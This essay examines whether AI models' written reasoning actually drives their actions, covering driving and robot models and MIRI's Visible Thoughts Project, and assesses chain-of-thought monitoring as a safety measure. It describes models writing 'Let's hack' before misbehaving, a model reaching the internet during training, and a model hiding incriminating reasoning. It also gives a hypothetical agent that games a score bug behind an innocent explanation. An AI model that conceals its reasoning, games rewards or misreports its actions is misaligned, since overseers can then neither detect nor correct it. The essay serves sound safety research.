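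A score can hide changes in the planned path, so in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured how far the path moved when they edited the reasoning of four driving models, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right". They subtracted the movement caused by rewording alone and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. The figures below cover the three models they tested on one collection of 349 driving events. The middle columns are calculated from their measurements, and the first of these averages three kinds of edit.

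| Model | Effect of changing the meaning, relative to blanking the cameras | Effect of deleting the reasoning | Times the car ended up on the side it stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoVLA | 5% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 17% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's words predict its direction well, but changing their meaning has little effect on its path. It seems to need some text in that position without depending much on the content. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to changes in meaning, but its stated direction predicts where the car ends up no better than a coin flip. Deleting its reasoning barely changes the path, so a test that only deleted the text would have missed the text's influence. The fourth model, ORION, was tested on a different dataset and behaved more like AutoVLA when its text was edited.

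The last column may exaggerate the contradictions because Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the sideways position of the path's endpoint, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right. The editing results measure how far the path moved, but not whether it moved in the way the new words implied.

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning depends on what the cameras show by erasing an object it had mentioned, such as a stopped truck, from the images. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as present, but the planned path didn't always change with it. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its explanation from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its planned path stayed about the same. This test is a useful check against made-up objects. Unlike the hint test, it can't find influences the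 model leaves out, because it starts with ones the model has already named.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report weaker effects for Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, its path didn't change. They tested only one scene, so this is weaker evidence than the 349 events. They also compared 13 models and found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about cause and effect on the road and how accurately it planned a path (r = −0.1). Good answers and good driving are therefore separate skills across models, but this comparison doesn't show whether any one model's path depends on its own reasoning.

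Some developers are trying to fix the problem through training. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared 200 pairs of outputs from two stages of Alpamayo's training. Further training often improved the planned path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then rewarded a model for reasoning that matched the scene, was consistent from step to step, and agreed with the action. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over training that only matched reasoning to actions, and by 18% over training on path accuracy. On artificial images of rare situations, the new model responded to the change 1.6 times as much as an existing one. But they acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent reasoning and still choose its action some other way. The reward makes contradictions rarer but doesn't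 prove that the reasoning affects the action.

### A robot that acts on its words

In some tasks, the words clearly matter. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives an instruction such as "turn on the stove", writes a short description of the scene and the next movement, and then acts. The researchers replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran 600 attempts in each condition.

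| Instruction | Reasoning | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | The robot's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot had the same faulty instruction and the same camera view. Supplying the right reasoning raised its success rate by almost 48 points, so the reasoning must have affected its movements. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the right reasoning would bring the robot to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate, but it remained 38 points short. The instruction evidently still had some influence apart from the reasoning, although the conflict between the two may also have lowered the robot's success rate.

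All ten of these tasks took place in the same scene, so the robot couldn't tell from the picture what to do. That is probably why the words mattered so much. In an earlier run, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on these tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene revealed more of the goal. The driving models, by contrast, mostly had input that made the words unnecessary.

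This clear pass on the editing test provides little information about hidden influences. The robot's text names an object and a movement but gives hardly any reasons. If the arm tends to reach for objects on the right, these four conditions would not reveal it.

### From chains of thought to imitated speech

None of these experiments tested an agent that had learned from people thinking aloud. Hu and Clune came close when they replaced their agent's thoughts with the solver's, but the training thoughts came from a program. *Game-TARS* did learn from speech, and its developers compared different amounts of thinking and found that writing thoughts affects how well the agent plays. To learn whether the content of those thoughts matters, someone would have to change it, for example from "head back to the shelter" to "keep digging", and watch what the agent does. They would only need access to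 the text before the agent acts on it.

The most transferable finding is that the influence of words depends on what other information the agent can use. A fast shooting game probably resembles the driving tests, since the screen and the agent's recent moves determine most of its actions. Choosing between two equally visible goals in Minecraft is closer to the robot's situation, and there the agent's thoughts are more likely to influence its choice. So a developer can't test a few moments of play and assume that the result holds for the rest.

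ByteDance's filter for selecting thoughts should help with the editing test, because it favours text the agent acts on. It doesn't help with the second test, because it doesn't check what influenced the player.

METR's reassuring result is harder to apply to imitated speech. Reasoning models are trained partly on rewards for correct answers, which favors writing down any working they need. An imitator learns to write what people said, when they said it, and people work much out silently. If a player plans three moves ahead and says only "okay, this way", an agent that copies her has no text in which to plan. It has to plan inside the network or play worse, and either way it will say as little as she did.

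An agent can also learn omissions through imitation. A language model may leave out a hint because of how it learned to answer questions. A think-aloud agent can learn a habit from a player's actions and learn from her speech not to mention it, as the frog did with its drift to the left. The best influences to test are therefore ones that people tend to overlook, such as the position of identical items. A developer could put four identical chests in a row in Minecraft and see whether the agent prefers the right-most one, as shoppers did with the stockings. If it does, and the players in the training recordings show the same preference, the developer could then check whether the agent's thoughts ever mention the chest's position.

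## The case for imitated thinking as a safety measure

Some researchers want to read an AI system's thoughts so that they can notice a dangerous or deceptive plan in time to intervene. They hope that a system trained on human thoughts will plan in words its operators can follow.

### A dataset of a storyteller's thoughts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, privately tried to build a dataset of human thoughts in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. That November, MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered the public $1.2 million to build it. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make it easier to understand. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, pointed out that many plans for controlling advanced AI assume people will be able to inspect a system's thinking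 for early signs of deception. He had little hope for such plans, but he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted evidence on whether modern systems could work through human-readable steps at all.

The project used text adventures, in which a dungeon master describes a scene, a player types an action, and the dungeon master continues the story. Language models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and MIRI thought an introspective author could explain how they decided what to write next. Authors would write the dungeon master's thoughts along with the story. The system's operators would see these thoughts, but the player would not.

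In MIRI's example, the player's character, a student at a magical academy, is on the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior, when someone shouts in the distance. According to the dungeon master's thoughts, the shout comes from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just found a zombie. Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so in the text the player sees, Lior only hopes that Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

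A full story would have about 1,000 steps, each with around 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of narrative. MIRI estimated that writing one would take a skilled author two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten acceptable stories and $1 million for a further batch of 100.

With the dataset finished, MIRI planned to train a language model in two modes. In one, the model would read the story so far and predict the next thought, and in the other, it would read the story and that thought and write the next passage. The model would imitate human thoughts rather than produce rationales, and MIRI stressed that these thoughts should play an active part in producing the text. By MIRI's criteria, the method would succeed if an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict where the story was about to go, and an operator who disliked the story could change it by editing them.

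### Why the project closed

Readers of the announcement objected that the stories were too long. Language models of the time could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, far less than one story, so these readers wanted many short stories by different people. The organisers replied that authors find it easier to keep a long story going, but said they were willing to pay for good short ones too.

Pay was another complaint. At 300,000 words per story, the first ten prizes paid about 6.7 cents a word, but the $1 million batch paid only 3.3 cents. One critic thought this was too little to attract skilled writers, who could earn 6 to 10 cents a word elsewhere. In March 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and offered $10 a step for new stories, the same rate as the $1 million batch. MIRI's later guidelines also required applicants to write two paid samples before getting a contract. MIRI stopped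 recruiting writers in October 2023.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. MIRI had hoped to get a new kind of dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but neither happened. The field had also moved on, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily still useful. The closure is evidence that such data are hard to produce, but not that the hypothesis was wrong, because it couldn't be tested without the dataset.

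### Diagnose, correct and stop

Hu and Clune are more confident. They argue that developers who can watch an agent think during training can find out why it fails, or decide that it isn't ready for release. If the agent gets stuck later, developers can give it a better thought. They can also stop it before it does something dangerous. Hu and Clune give the example of a self-driving car that plans to run a red light to get its passenger to the shops faster. In their BabyAI test, halting the agent prevented almost all of the forbidden acts.

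They also argue that making AI as safe as a flawed human would be a major advance, and that readable thoughts let people catch an agent's human flaws before they turn into actions. The thoughts can reveal a flaw such as recklessness, but monitoring them works badly against a habit of giving false but persuasive reasons, because those reasons can persuade the monitor too.

The safety argument depends on four premises:

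1. People's narrations carry the reasons for what they do.
2. A system that imitates those narrations also learns the link between reasons and actions.
3. The link survives when developers go on to train the system for reward.
4. A reader can recognise danger in the words.

A monitor can be useful even if these four conditions don't always hold. If each one held for 90% of dangerous plans, independently of the others, the monitor would catch about 66% of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That would be worth having as one protection among several, but far too little to rely on alone.

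### People with something to hide

People should be able to describe their own dangerous plans when they think aloud. Someone who works out a deception in several steps has to attend to each step, and Ericsson and Simon's account of thinking aloud applies best to thoughts a person is attending to. The influences people overlook, such as the position of a pair of stockings on display, are mostly small biases in one direction. A monitor could miss all of these influences and still detect a deceptive plan.

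People rarely state bad intentions aloud when they know they are being recorded. For example, a paid player who finds a bug that gives her free points has good reason to talk about something else while she exploits it, because her employer is recording her voice. If the training data includes players like her, a model that imitates them learns to pair cheating with innocent remarks. If developers remove those players, the model has no examples of people stating a bad intention and then acting on it.

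MIRI's fiction can give a model more examples than recorded speech would of private thoughts that openly describe what the public text conceals. A dungeon master keeps secrets all the time, and an author can write thousands of these steps without embarrassment. In the academy story, for example, the thoughts mention the zombie, but the text for the player leaves it out. The model might still treat this as a storytelling convention and not describe its own secrets openly in its thoughts.

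Written thoughts have gaps too. Under MIRI's guidelines, the dungeon master didn't need to justify every detail. In one example, the thoughts specify only that a magical creature will appear, and the story makes it a centaur. Two people took turns writing a sample story, so that the person who wrote a thought never wrote the passage based on it. This exposed thoughts that were too vague and stopped the writers from inventing a thought to fit a passage they already had in mind. It also means that the recorded thought wasn't the reasoning of the person who wrote the passage.

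### Learning to act on the thought

Some readers of MIRI's announcement doubted that the thoughts would reveal anything about how the model produced its story, since it might predict the thoughts and the story in unrelated ways. This can happen even when the thought comes first, if the scene already determines the move, as it did at the locked red door.

The events in a story seldom determine what happens next, so stories are useful for learning the link between thoughts and actions. Suppose any of 20 students could have shouted, all equally likely. Without the thought, the model can at best give Morven's name a probability of 1/20, which adds ln 20, about 3.0, to the loss. A model that reads the thought can bring this close to zero. Training therefore strongly favours a model that uses its thoughts. Hu and Clune's agent did much better with the solver's thoughts than with its own, which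 shows that a network can learn to do this.

Here the model learns to carry out a decision it has already stated. It may have no stated reason for choosing Morven over the other 19 students. MIRI accepted this limit. It described its project as less ambitious than Circuits, a line of research that examines the inside of neural networks directly, because the project left open how the model would arrive at its thoughts. An operator who only wants to stop a harmful plan may not need to know where the plan came from.

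Soares wrote that the method would have to generalise beyond stories to matter for advanced AI. In tests on driving models, the planned paths often barely changed when researchers edited the reasoning, which suggests that this generalisation won't happen automatically.

### What rewards do to readable thoughts

Imitation alone tends to keep a system near the level of the people it copies. Developers who want a more capable system usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The most doubtful premise in the safety case is that the system's thoughts remain readable after this further training.

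*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, gives two reasons to hope that people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. First, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Second, the model has learned what words mean from human writing, so by default it uses them much as people do. Imitating human writing therefore makes it likely that a person can read the steps the architecture forces the model to write down.

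Rewards for results don't protect that readability. Suppose a Frogger agent writes a readable thought on 90% of its attempts and a private shorthand on the other 10%. It crosses safely 80% of the time after a readable thought and 90% after shorthand. The developer repeatedly lets it play, keeps the successful attempts and retrains it on them. After $n$ rounds, the odds of shorthand are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{n}$$

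These invented figures give the following results:

| Rounds of training | Attempts with shorthand | Overall success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 81% |
| 10 | 27% | 83% |
| 20 | 54% | 85% |
| 40 | 93% | 89% |

The shorthand spread because it worked slightly better, not because anyone chose it. If both styles had worked equally well, their shares would have stayed about the same. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English.

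Rewarding thoughts that look sensible and well behaved might not prevent this, because a model can avoid a penalty for a bad thought either by dropping the plan or by no longer mentioning it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a policy against scoring chains of thought during reinforcement learning for this reason. The company found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It saw no clear loss of *monitorability*, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. But it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly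 agrees with the analysis.

This complicates the case for training on human thoughts, since imitation also supervises the words directly. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to follow a certain style could make it less faithful. But a grader that looks for good behaviour rewards innocent thoughts, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce whatever the author wrote, including a plan to keep the zombie a secret. A developer could also train by imitation first and then not grade the thoughts during reward training.

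Leaving a model's chain of thought ungraded may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes Astra's safety documentation, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". If OpenAI kept to its policy of not directly grading the thoughts while training Astra, monitorability fell anyway.

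OpenAI offers some reassurance. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a less revealing model would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment beyond the chain of thought.

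A change in architecture could weaken the case further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes experts' concern about Astra's reported use of looped transformers. These pass information through the same layers several times, so a model can do more computation before it produces any text. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

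The best reply is that developers can measure the loss of monitorability and stop training. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. But if the developer of the Frogger agent stopped after ten rounds to keep readable thoughts on 73% of attempts, the agent's success rate would be about six points lower than after forty rounds. The argument for imitated thinking therefore depends on developers being willing to accept a weaker system so that they can read its thoughts.

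### Recognising a dangerous thought

Sometimes a model's written thoughts make the danger obvious. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Monitors can also work quickly. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfigured network. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That system also examines the model's internal activity and tool use, so we can't credit the quick detection to readable thoughts alone.

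Monitoring is easiest when the reasoning contains obvious phrases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring *legibility*, whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the result. A legible thought can still leave out the part that matters, especially when an agent has learned something that none of the people it learned from noticed.

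### A player better than its narrators

Suppose an agent has played millions of games of Frogger and crosses the river more often than any person. It has found a quirk in the game's code that no player has ever spotted. Whenever two cars in the bottom lane come within a square of each other, the last log on the river arrives half a second late. When the agent sees the cars bunch up, it waits half a second for no visible reason and then sets off.

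The agent could explain the pause in ordinary English as "The cars in the bottom lane are close together, so the last log will be late." Human vocabulary is good enough for this, because people can combine familiar words to describe something new. But nobody in the training data has said this, so an agent that imitates players closely is much more likely to write "I'll wait for a safer moment," which is true but would fit almost any pause.

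Some regularities would be harder to put into words. The delay might depend on the contents of all 49 squares in the agent's view, each with a different weight. The agent could print the 49 weights, and a person could read every number without understanding why they predict a late log. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests studying whether an AI monitor can understand reasoning that people can't. If the monitor explained the weights in plain English, a person would have to trust that explanation, which might also be unfaithful.

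Waiting for a late log is harmless even if nobody understands why the agent does it. But suppose the quirk sometimes credits the frog with a crossing it never made. The agent stays on the bank, collects the points and writes "I'll wait for a safer moment." A reader would think the agent was being cautious. The developer could catch this by comparing the score with the frog's position, but that check relies on the agent's behaviour rather than its explanation.

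This objection is weaker for the plans people fear most. An agent may use a technique no human knows to deceive an operator or get around a security control, but people have long had words for those aims. Korbak and colleagues also think many of the most severe harms would probably require planning ahead and avoiding detection, which takes extended reasoning. A monitor therefore has a better chance of recognising what an agent is trying to do than of judging whether its methods are safe.

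A developer could go further and allow the agent to act only on reasons that people can state and check. To enforce this, the part of the agent that chooses actions would have to receive only the stated reason. If that part could also see the board, it could use the quirk without the agent mentioning it, and the rule would restrict only what the agent says.

Such a rule would cost performance whenever the agent's advantage came from something people couldn't state. Say the quirk matters on one crossing in five. On those crossings, the agent succeeds 90% of the time if it uses the quirk and 40% if it relies on ordinary reasons. On the rest it succeeds 95% of the time either way. Its overall success rate would be

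$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.94$$

without the rule and

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

with it. The whole ten-point loss comes from a fifth of the crossings, so the developer might make an exception there. The agent could write "I expect the last log to be late, but I can't say why," much as an experienced player might say that a move just feels right. The developer could then test those moves in a simulator before allowing them. As the agent gets further ahead of human players, it will probably need this exception more often, and the developer will have to rely less on its words and more on the simulator.
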